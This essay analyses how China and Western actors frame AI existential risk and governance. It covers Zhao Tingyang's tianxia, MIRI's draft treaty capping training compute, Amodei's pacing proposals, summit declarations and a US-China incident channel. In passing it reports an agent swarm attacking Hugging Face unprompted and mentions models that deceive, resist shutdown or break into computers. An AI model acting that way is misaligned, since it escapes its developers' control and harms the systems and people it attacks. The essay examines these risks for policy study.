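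For AI, this division gives little guidance, because the same data centre can be both a domestic matter and a danger to everyone. If a tianxia authority learned of an unsafe training run in Shenzhen and ordered the company to stop, a Chinese official who followed the 2026 white paper would call this interference in China's internal affairs. Zhao would have to side with the authority or admit that tianxia cannot manage the risk he says requires it. An American president would object just as strongly to an order to stop a run in Texas.

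Zhao also departs from the official tone in smaller ways. When Hans Feger of the Free University of Berlin said that Chinese tradition lacks the idea of an autonomous individual, Zhao agreed that this absence had brought China many disasters and wanted the idea transplanted into Chinese philosophy. He told the same meeting that a new despotism, ruling through technology, was approaching. A worldwide authority able to monitor every large computer would be very useful to such a regime, and Zhao's safeguards against this are the weighted votes of his experts.

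Some of Zhao's ethics would be easier for rivals to share than his politics. He rewrites the golden rule so that people should not do to others what *the others* do not want. A host who loves chilli and serves it to a guest who cannot bear it obeys the traditional rule, since he would gladly eat it himself, but breaks Zhao's. Applied to AI, Zhao's rule means that a company should not expose people to a danger they have not accepted. This is the kind of prohibition Walzer expected to find in thin morality, and it needs no world government. It needs a limit, however, because someone will object to almost anything.

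### Other Chinese answers, and Yang Qingfeng's

Zhao is more alarmed than most Chinese philosophers. Song found much less panic about existential risk among them than in Western debate, and she suggested this is because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers do not place humans at the top of the universe. Fei Gai, who writes on Daoist religion, compares a superintelligence to the immortals and looks forward to "Digital Celestials". Chenyang Li would include AI among the things Confucians should appreciate and care for. Fenghe Liu, who draws on Buddhism, thinks a conscious machine is impossible. Chunsong Gan, a Confucian, is as worried as Zhao, because a conscious robot might define its own goals and use its superior strength to protect them.

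These differences weaken any claim that Chinese tradition leads to a single view of AI, whether calm or fearful. A Daoist priest and a Confucian scholar could read the same classics and disagree about whether to shut down an AI system.

Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan University who works on the ethics of technology, takes superintelligence seriously but does not use it to argue for tianxia. In an article in the journal *Social Sciences in China*, Yang criticizes the belief that AI develops continuously from narrow systems through general intelligence to superintelligence. On that view, each stage is a better tool than the last, in a progression that began with computer hardware. Yang compares the real process to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. He distinguishes a technical break, when AI turns from a tool into an agent; a philosophical break, when it possesses knowledge in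 its own right; and an ontological break, when its existence puts human existence in question.

If Yang is right, rules that work for today's AI may not work after one of the breaks. A company can recall a faulty tool and compensate the customers, but these remedies don't work for an agent that pursues its own aims. Zhao puts nearly all the danger at the moment of self-awareness, but Yang gives regulators an earlier change to look for, from tool to agent, which has already begun in systems that book travel, write software or run a warehouse on their own.

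In the abstract of a second article, *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) says that philosophers describe the danger as an existential problem, social scientists as an ontological risk, and scientists as a catastrophic risk. He then considers four scientific responses, including "scientist AI" and superalignment. Scientist AI is Yoshua Bengio's idea of a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Yang notes that people often consider it too idealistic. Superalignment is the attempt to keep AI that is much more capable than humans in line with human aims, and Yang thinks it has a solid logical foundation.

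Yang's method is easier to share than Zhao's because laboratories could use it without accepting a theory of world order. A laboratory in California could adopt scientist AI while one in Shanghai worked on superalignment, and if one approach failed, the other would still be available. Zhao can fairly answer that a company under pressure to beat its rivals may adopt neither approach, which is why he wanted a political solution.

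Yang is also closer to the people who write rules. Yang and colleagues (2026) prepared a report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, for the Shanghai conference of July 2026, and a Fudan centre on AI governance published it. Its advisers included Duan Weiwen, from the same academy as Zhao, and Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, whose staff help to write the country's technical standards. Unlike tianxia, the point at which an AI agent must stop and ask a human being can be specified in a technical standard.

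## Whether Western survival arguments stay thin

Zhao Tingyang's fear that AI might end humanity led him to propose a new world order. Western writers who share the fear face a similar difficulty, because any plan to stop companies and governments from building a dangerous system gives some people power over others. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 avoided this by proposing no specific measures. A draft treaty from MIRI, an essay by the head of Anthropic and the American policy of staying ahead of China are all more specific, so there is more in them to dispute.

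### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at MIRI, sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would limit training runs by the number of floating-point operations, the steps of arithmetic that chips perform. Runs of up to 10²² operations would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need permission and have to accept monitoring, and nobody could go above 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that limit, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times. Companies could keep running their existing models.

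According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), China would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into buildings that inspectors can monitor. Its laboratories would have to report the code and data behind each monitored run and get approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. China would also have to protect whistleblowers who report violations, a large change for the country that imprisoned Gao Yu.

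The United States would take on the same duties, and none of them depends on a view of democracy, development or civilization. Scher and colleagues add that a government might want the halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment. For Washington and Beijing, most of the treaty passes the separability test. The cap on training also passes the content test, and it passes the breach test once both sides agree on how to count operations.

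The restrictions on research are harder to apply. To keep better training methods from undermining the cap, MIRI would also restrict research that could "dramatically reduce" the computing power that dangerous models need. A doctoral student in Hefei who finds a way to train models with a third less computing power might be breaking the treaty or doing ordinary engineering, depending on who interprets "dramatically".

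The restrictions would also cover better AI chips and better ways of making them. China is behind in chip production, so this would keep its engineers from catching up. Scher and colleagues count the loss of America's technological lead among the treaty's drawbacks, yet American companies would keep their stronger models and the chips to run them on. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to an estimate in the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China's AI runs on American chips*. Beijing could say that these restrictions, like a simple cap on training, would freeze an existing inequality.

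Countries outside the treaty would have more to complain about. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous agreement, and members would aim their export controls mainly at non-members. If India stayed out and a company in Hyderabad started a training run above the limit, members could withhold chips, freeze assets and refuse visas. If nothing else worked, they could attack the data centre with hackers or missiles, as long as they explained their reasons publicly. MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent, but there the Security Council authorizes force. Under the draft, a state could act on its own evidence, and the Executive Council would review the action. China would accept much of what it now condemns, including a closed group at the top and force inside another country's borders.

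Scher and colleagues reply that a halt has to cover everyone to work. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. A treaty without enforcement would reward whoever cheated. These are good reasons to stop the company in Hyderabad but weaker reasons to leave India off the council. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because it reflects who has power and can change the rules quickly. A council that included India would be slower, but it might have fewer countries to coerce.

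They also allow conditions that have little to do with survival. World leaders might refuse to lift the halt until they have dealt with unemployment or the concentration of power. With unanimous voting, either government could then block the technology until the other changed its economic policy.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wants something much milder. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet. Scher and colleagues cite his earlier estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

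In his first step, leading companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for the others. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, with close attention to verification.

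The first step is thin, because a laboratory in Hangzhou could admit evaluators without changing its politics. It would still be awkward between rivals. Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, an American organization, and Beijing would be unlikely to trust its findings about American models. Anthropic might be just as reluctant to give Chinese evaluators the same access as its employees.

The third step has four levels, according to the New Indian Express opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. They rise from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and all four concern survival or control. The third level, a speed limit on AI's improvement of itself, does badly on the breach test. Amodei models it on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the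 same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei has kept the speed limit as one of the five principles for legislation in his second essay on pacing, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

The second step fails the separability test. Crossing out "democratic" and "authoritarian" changes the obligations, because Chinese companies would then join the American ones in setting the limits instead of waiting for the third step.

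Besides chip controls, Amodei wants democracies to prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as writing that a key part of pacing is "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, he expected the measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". China would have to help limit a shared danger while accepting that it would fall further behind.

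He had gone further in a January 2026 essay, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, where he wanted democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official deciding whether China can safely accept an American lead would probably remember this, even though the pacing plan doesn't depend on it and should in fairness be judged without it.

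In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci thought Amodei's case for export controls might be sound, but would begin with what everyone stands to lose. That argument would be thin, and Amodei could make it without changing his mind about the Communist Party.

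### A lead to spend and a lead to keep

The US government values the lead too, though less consistently and with less talk of survival. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China led, "nothing else would matter". President Trump, meanwhile, has called fear of AI a "hoax".

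Washington's demands on China over chips and distillation are mostly commercial and make sense without any concern about extinction. The administration has also been willing to compromise on them. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips and has held back from sanctions over distillation, partly because China could cut off rare earths. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) attributes the looser chip rules partly to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. A government that thought human survival depended on keeping its AI lead over China would probably not give up that lead for chip sales.

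Amodei replies that the lead is a means to safety. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that if the two countries were evenly matched, both would rationally keep pushing the technology forward. The figures partly support him. 80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, which is less than the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With an 18-month lead, American companies could stop for a year and still be six months ahead.

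But this works only if they are willing to use up the lead. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would gain time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. A lead that nobody intends to use up protects a company's market or a country's power. Both may be worth protecting, but they go beyond survival. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public.

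Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, treats restrictions as a bargaining tool. Salib argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling China's AI to get a mutual one. Under his approach, the threat is no longer needed once both sides sign. A practical way to recognize that a restriction is only a means to an end is that its supporters can say when they would lift it.

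The New Indian Express columnist found a further difficulty in a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Its model has two players, a leader and a laggard, who weigh the benefit of winning against the harm of losing control. In some cases both pause, in others both race, and in others both would pause if they trusted each other. In the case called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. According to the column, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting the laggard's chip supply does not end it.

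Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose Beijing thinks a sprint has a 30 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 points, and a 15 per cent chance, the preprint's figure, of a catastrophe worth minus 150. The sprint is then worth 30 minus 22.5, or 7.5 points. Pausing is worth nothing, so Beijing sprints. If it comes to believe that the catastrophe would be worth minus 300, the sprint is worth minus 15 and it pauses. With the catastrophe still at minus 150, chip controls might also work, by cutting the chance of winning to 20 per cent and the value of the sprint to minus 2.5. But if the controls also lead Beijing to expect that pausing will leave it permanently second, which it counts as minus 10, it will sprint despite them.

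The table applies the three tests to the main demands.

| Demand | Content | Separability | Breach | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty: cap on training | Passes | Passes | Passes | Both sides can count operations the same way. |
| Treaty: limits on research | Partly | Passes | Fails | They keep the cap effective but freeze China's chipmaking, and "dramatically" has no number. |
| Treaty: sanctions and force against outsiders | Partly | Partly | Partly | A halt needs enforcement, but does not require two countries to run it. |
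| Essay: evaluators inside companies | Passes | Passes | Partly | They can check a company's promises, but no shared standard exists yet. |
| Essay: limits agreed among democracies | Fails | Fails | Fails | Membership depends on the form of government, and nobody has set the limits. |
| Essay: four levels of agreement with China | Passes | Passes | Partly | Inspectors have no way to measure the speed of self-improvement. |
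| Essay: a wider American lead | Fails | Fails | Fails | China can't share the aim, and no agreement defines a sufficient lead. |
| US policy: chip controls | Fails | Fails | Fails | Washington alone decides what is forbidden. |

### Who gets to define the risk

Chinese critics have a more general objection, which covers even the thinnest of these demands. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, wondered why a threat to survival had failed to unite governments. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy republished the article after it appeared in *China Daily*. The argument runs:

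1. People can measure the effects of a nuclear weapon, but nobody can convince everyone whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a superintelligent takeover.
2. Governments and companies therefore emphasize the dangers that suit their own strengths.
3. The accepted definition of the danger shapes technical standards, markets and even the world order.
4. Therefore whoever gets a definition accepted as scientific consensus gains power over everyone else's technology.

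Dong thinks American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Dong also thinks Europe emphasizes ethics because it has experience in regulation, and describes China's claim that "AI safety is a global public good" as a narrative that challenges Western dominance.

American lobbying is evidence for the second premise. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described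 an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

A claim can be true even when the people making it benefit from being believed. A locksmith who warns of burglaries will sell more locks if people believe him, but the burglaries may be real. His neighbours can ask the police, or check whether people who don't sell locks have been robbed. The same applies to Dong's contrast with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty served the five countries that kept their weapons, but the spread of such weapons was still dangerous.

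One way to tell a real survival argument about AI from a self-serving one is to check whether people with different interests also make it. China's standards committee, which has no reason to advertise American companies, warned about models that deceive people and resist shutdown. Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao have spoken of existential danger from inside Chinese institutions. It also matters whether the proposed remedy would hurt the person proposing it. Scher and colleagues sell no models, and their cap would end the business of building larger ones. Amodei's case is more mixed. Liu Shaoshan of a Shenzhen AI institute, who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that portraying AI as decisive for civilization raises a company's valuation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua added that Chinese open-source models threaten Anthropic's business. But the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, so the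 company's positions have not simply won it favor with the government.

Independent tests are better evidence about a claim than anyone's motives for making it. METR, which did not build the agents, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had little to gain from the embarrassment. The incident supports the claim that AI agents can act against their developers' wishes, though it falls far short of showing that they could kill everyone. The claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world has not been tested in a comparable way. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asked which capabilities the lead would cover, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asked why the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

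Dong would let different models of governance compete and inform one another, without a single global framework. This is sensible for biased chatbots, since officials in Brussels and Beijing could try different rules for two years and compare the complaints. It would not work for a system that could kill everyone, because one country's failed experiment could leave nobody to learn from it. But Dong also accepts that solid research and practical safeguards are necessary however people define the risk. Two governments could follow that advice by agreeing on a single safeguard, such as a shutdown test, while still disagreeing about which danger is greatest.

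### Premises and additions

The first four rows of the table give the premises of the survival argument, and the last gives what each party adds to it.

| | Chinese officials | MIRI | Amodei | White House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity | Warn of loss of control but do not mention extinction | Accepts; expects catastrophe from superintelligence built with present methods | Accepts a serious risk | President calls the fear a "hoax" |
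| Every state has an interest in preventing that | Accept in general terms | Accepts | Accepts, but doubts that authoritarian governments would comply | No clear position |
| No state can prevent it alone | Accept | Accepts | Accepts in part, since democracies can start without China | Relies on winning |
| A shared interest is a reason to cooperate | Accept, on equal terms | Accepts, with inspections | Accepts, as far as possible | Talks to Beijing but puts winning first |
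| Additions | Sovereignty, equal access, the six values, an end to technology restrictions | Control by two countries, force against outsiders | Democratic leadership, chip controls, a wider American lead | American leadership for its own sake |

Chinese officials and MIRI agree that no country can manage AI's dangers alone, but they disagree about sovereignty, since MIRI would let foreign inspectors into American and Chinese laboratories. Amodei is closer to MIRI on those dangers but closer to the White House on China. He could move towards Beijing without giving up his fears about AI by saying on what terms he would support lifting the chip controls.

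## What China and Western governments have agreed, and how far the language can be trusted

On 1 November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk at a summit in England. The declaration left out the Initiative's six values, its complaint about exclusive groups and its mention of a shared future. The British government, which hosted the summit, listed 28 countries and the European Union as signatories, though MIRI counts thirty countries. China's signature is some evidence that Beijing would accept a shorter text than its own.

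### Bletchley and Paris

The signatories wrote that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and listed problems of control among the possible causes. This is the closest China has come to the first premise of the survival framing in a joint text with Western governments, though a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

The commitments are much weaker than the warning. Governments resolved to identify shared risks, study them together and write policies that could differ with national circumstances. They also said that companies building the most powerful models have a strong responsibility to test them. A government could hardly break these promises except by doing nothing, so the declaration fails the breach test. It also goes beyond survival to cover bias, privacy, human rights and help for developing countries.

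China stayed out of the more demanding work that followed. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds for severe risks, including models that evade human oversight. China attended but did not sign, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined a separate set of promises by developers.

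At the Paris summit in February 2025, China was among about 60 governments and organizations that endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement calls for wider access, less concentrated markets, attention to jobs and energy use, and AI that is safe and trustworthy. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

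China signed the Paris statement and the United States did not, but that does not show that China cared more about AI safety. The statement has no warning of catastrophe like the one at Bletchley. Most of it concerns development, which China was already promoting, so Beijing gave up nothing by signing.

Neither text contains the phrase "community with a shared future", but China and 53 African states put it in the title of their Beijing Declaration of September 2024. Chinese diplomats seem to use the phrase only where their partners will accept it.

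### Human control of weapons

China's record on military AI is mixed. In The Hague in February 2023, it joined about 60 governments in calling for responsible military use of AI, with humans remaining responsible and accountable for decisions. It did not endorse the follow-up text, the Blueprint for Action, which 61 countries supported in Seoul in September 2024. It has also stayed out of a separate American-led declaration on military AI. At the next summit in the Hague series, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and both China and the United States declined.

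The Seoul blueprint included a demand for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear weapons. China gave no detailed public reason for rejecting the blueprint. But two months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima wording is narrower than the Seoul wording. The Seoul wording covers a program that sorts radar signals and warns a president of incoming missiles, because the program would help inform his decision. The Lima wording probably does not cover such a program, as long as the president gives the order himself. Each government included nearly the same sentence in its own account of the Lima meeting, but they signed no joint document and set up no way to check compliance.

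### One dialogue with two names

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a more practical commitment. According to China's list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides will hold a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and will set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list also includes a tariff arrangement and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo, but it does not mention a shared future.

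In its own list, the White House calls the same talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). China's list keeps "AI" in both Chinese and English.

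Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers use it only for machines that nobody has built yet. This disagreement could matter for the breach test. Under the researchers' definition, a lawyer could argue that a duty to report "SI incidents" does not apply until such a machine exists. Under Trump's, the ban on superintelligence that MIRI wants would cover spam filters. The governments could avoid both problems by defining the systems they mean.

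Each side also attached its own politics to the dialogue. Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Both governments had agreed to hold the dialogue even though Guo and Kratsios contradicted each other about its purpose, which is an example of separability in practice.

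The two leaders also differed widely on how much needed to change. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Xi at the White House calling for AI that is "always under human control". Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue would advance there. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release.

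The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. The account doesn't mention the dialogue, the incident channel, model testing, weapons or a community with a shared future. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but the account doesn't tie that plan to AI.

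Bessent made the bigger claim on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

Bessent also described the understanding in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and then to launching a "major military operation". An air-defence gun that fires at an incoming drone by itself would break the first version but probably not the others. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep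 humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump was vague too. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal safeguards for AI would be good. Asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian outlet Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

Both governments put the 2024 nuclear pledge in writing, so it has a firmer basis than the wider military understanding of 2026. None of the texts in the table contains shared-future language.

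| Text | China | United States | Firmest commitment on safety | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Humans stay responsible for military uses of AI | No agreed standard |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Identify and study shared risks | Only through complete inaction |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | No | Yes | Human control over what informs a nuclear decision as well as the decision | No agreed inspection |
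| Lima, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Clear if a machine launched on its own, though too late |
| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | No | AI that is safe and trustworthy, in general terms | No agreed standard |
| Washington, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel | A meeting that never happens or a channel that never opens |
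| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By Bessent's account | By Bessent's account | A human takes part in major military decisions | No written text to compare with conduct |

### The phrase as an instrument of power

In 2018 Tobin gave a bold version of the strategic reading. She inferred from Party texts that Beijing wants a network of partnerships centred on China to replace American alliances, and wants other countries to see its political system as better than electoral democracy. In a 2020 study for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, Rolland expected a looser arrangement, a partial hegemony over much of the developing world in which China would have great influence without governing directly. The political scientists Andrew Nathan and Boshu Zhang compared the phrase with China's conduct in an article subtitled *Rhetoric and Reality in Chinese Foreign Policy under Xi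 Jinping*.

Comparing China's words with its conduct is a sensible way to judge them. In 2016, for example, a tribunal set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified, rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea in a case brought by the Philippines. China refused to accept the ruling, though its officials speak of the international rule of law as part of building the shared future. They can fairly object that the United States has never ratified the convention, but that gives the Philippines no reason to trust China's talk of a shared future.

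In AI policy, some good evidence supports the strategic reading. Chinese academics openly described the 2023 Initiative as a way to gain power over the terms of debate, China founded WAICO in Shanghai, and Guo linked even a dialogue between two governments to UN reform.

The joint texts are harder to explain if Beijing's main aim is to spread the phrase. Chinese negotiators would then presumably have fought for it at Bletchley or in Washington, or refused to sign without it. A supporter of this reading could answer, perhaps correctly, that China spreads the phrase among friendly countries and gains respectability from the others. But if signing a text and refusing to sign one both count as evidence of the same strategy, the reading can't help predict what China will do next.

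One view is that China's talk of a shared future mainly serves its own interests. Strong evidence against this would be China accepting an AI rule that slowed its own companies, brought it no extra influence and came without relief from chip export controls. China has accepted intrusive rules before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997, international inspectors visit chemical plants in China. But that convention also binds the United States, and nobody has yet offered China an equal rule on AI.

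### MIRI's hopeful reading

MIRI argues that China has signalled willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017, and supports this mostly with quotations. The 2017 source is China's national AI development plan. The plan also set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so Tobin could cite it against MIRI's argument.

The changes to MIRI's memo show how easily a hopeful reader can read too much into official language. The July 2026 version introduced Xi's Shanghai speech as a warning "that AI could escape human control". The October version drops those words and presents Xi's own sentence about forestalling loss of control without that description, which is more accurate. Both versions quote two mild sentences from the Bletchley Declaration but, oddly, omit the one about catastrophic harm, which is the declaration's strongest support for MIRI's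 case.

Statements about safety are also weak evidence of a government's aims, because a government that fears runaway AI and one that only wants to look responsible can both call for human control. Political scientists therefore give more weight to costly signals, which are actions that a government without the stated aim would be unlikely to take. The warnings from China's standards committee are better evidence than a speech in Davos because the committee was mainly advising Chinese companies. A legal limit on self-improving AI would be stronger evidence still.

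The setting in Shenzhen is a reason for caution about Xi's remark there, because he wanted the meeting to go well and had little to lose by saying something friendly about AI safety. Washington had tightened its chip rules three days earlier, on 16 November, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said China needed to stop a "spiral" of export controls.

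The hopeful reading would be less plausible if Washington offered a narrow rule with no conditions about chips, such as a shared shutdown test, and Beijing refused it or insisted on adding the Initiative's other clauses. China's refusals in Seoul already count against that reading, but only slightly, because the United States refused the Paris and A Coruña texts for reasons that had little to do with whether it wanted to survive.

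The two readings are compatible, since Chinese leaders may want a world order that suits the Party and may also want to avoid being killed by an AI system. The closest thing to a test of the second motive is the Lima pledge to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China accepted it even though it included neither the "shared future" phrase nor China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But China had announced no plan to let machines launch its missiles, so the pledge was probably easy to accept.

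### Does a thin agreement need sincerity?

A negotiator may be able to do without an answer to the question of what Chinese leaders believe. The argument for this is short:

1. A government will keep an agreement if breaking it would leave the government worse off.
2. If other parties can detect a breach and respond to it, breaking the agreement has a cost.
3. If that cost is high enough, even a government that signed in bad faith has a reason to comply.
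4. Therefore an agreement with detectable breaches can work without sincerity.

The Soviet Union is a good test case because the same government kept an arms-control promise that others could check while breaking one that they couldn't. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections, and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1987 it signed a treaty with the United States to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It complied, and American inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed. The germ programme continued under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was in power the whole time the missiles were being scrapped.

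Detecting a breach is useless if the first clear sign of it is the catastrophe itself, so an agreement on AI would have to cover earlier, visible steps, such as training runs above a set size. The other side must also be willing to respond. If Washington caught a Chinese company over the limit but did nothing in order to protect a trade deal, Beijing might conclude that it could cheat without serious consequences. Washington might conclude the same if Beijing overlooked an American breach.

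The American philosopher John Rawls called an agreement that rests only on a balance of interests a *modus vivendi*, and he thought it would last only while the balance did. Two equally matched countries might respect a cap on AI training until one of them believed it was six months from a decisive lead. A government that feared losing control of its AI would still have a reason to respect the cap then, because winning the race wouldn't remove that danger.

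It helps if officials sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, whether or not they believe in a "shared future". A Leninist official who lies about democracy but fears runaway AI would be a better partner than an honest liberal official who thinks the fear is silly.

### What the incident channel would have to contain

The incident channel that the U.S. and China agreed to in September 2026 is useful only if the two governments use it to warn each other. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Stan, the White House fact sheet does not define a qualifying incident either.

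Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent getting into computers in either country without authorization was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks.

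The choice of threshold would determine when one government calls the other. For example, a Chinese company's agent, built to find weak passwords, might enter an Ohio hospital's computers on a Sunday and shut down its operating theatres on Tuesday. Under Triolo's trigger, Beijing should call on Sunday, or as soon as it knows, while under Chan's it could wait until Tuesday. If only accidents counted, Beijing would first have to find out whether someone at the company had ordered it, and Washington would have to believe the answer.

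Some duties would be much easier to check than others.

| Duty | Who would notice a breach | How much depends on good faith |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a call within an hour | The caller, immediately | Very little |
| Report an agent that has broken into computers in the other country | The victim, perhaps weeks later | Some |
| Say truthfully whether an attack was an accident | Intelligence agencies, if they have good sources | A lot |
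| Report a model that resisted shutdown inside a laboratory | Possibly nobody outside the laboratory | Nearly everything |

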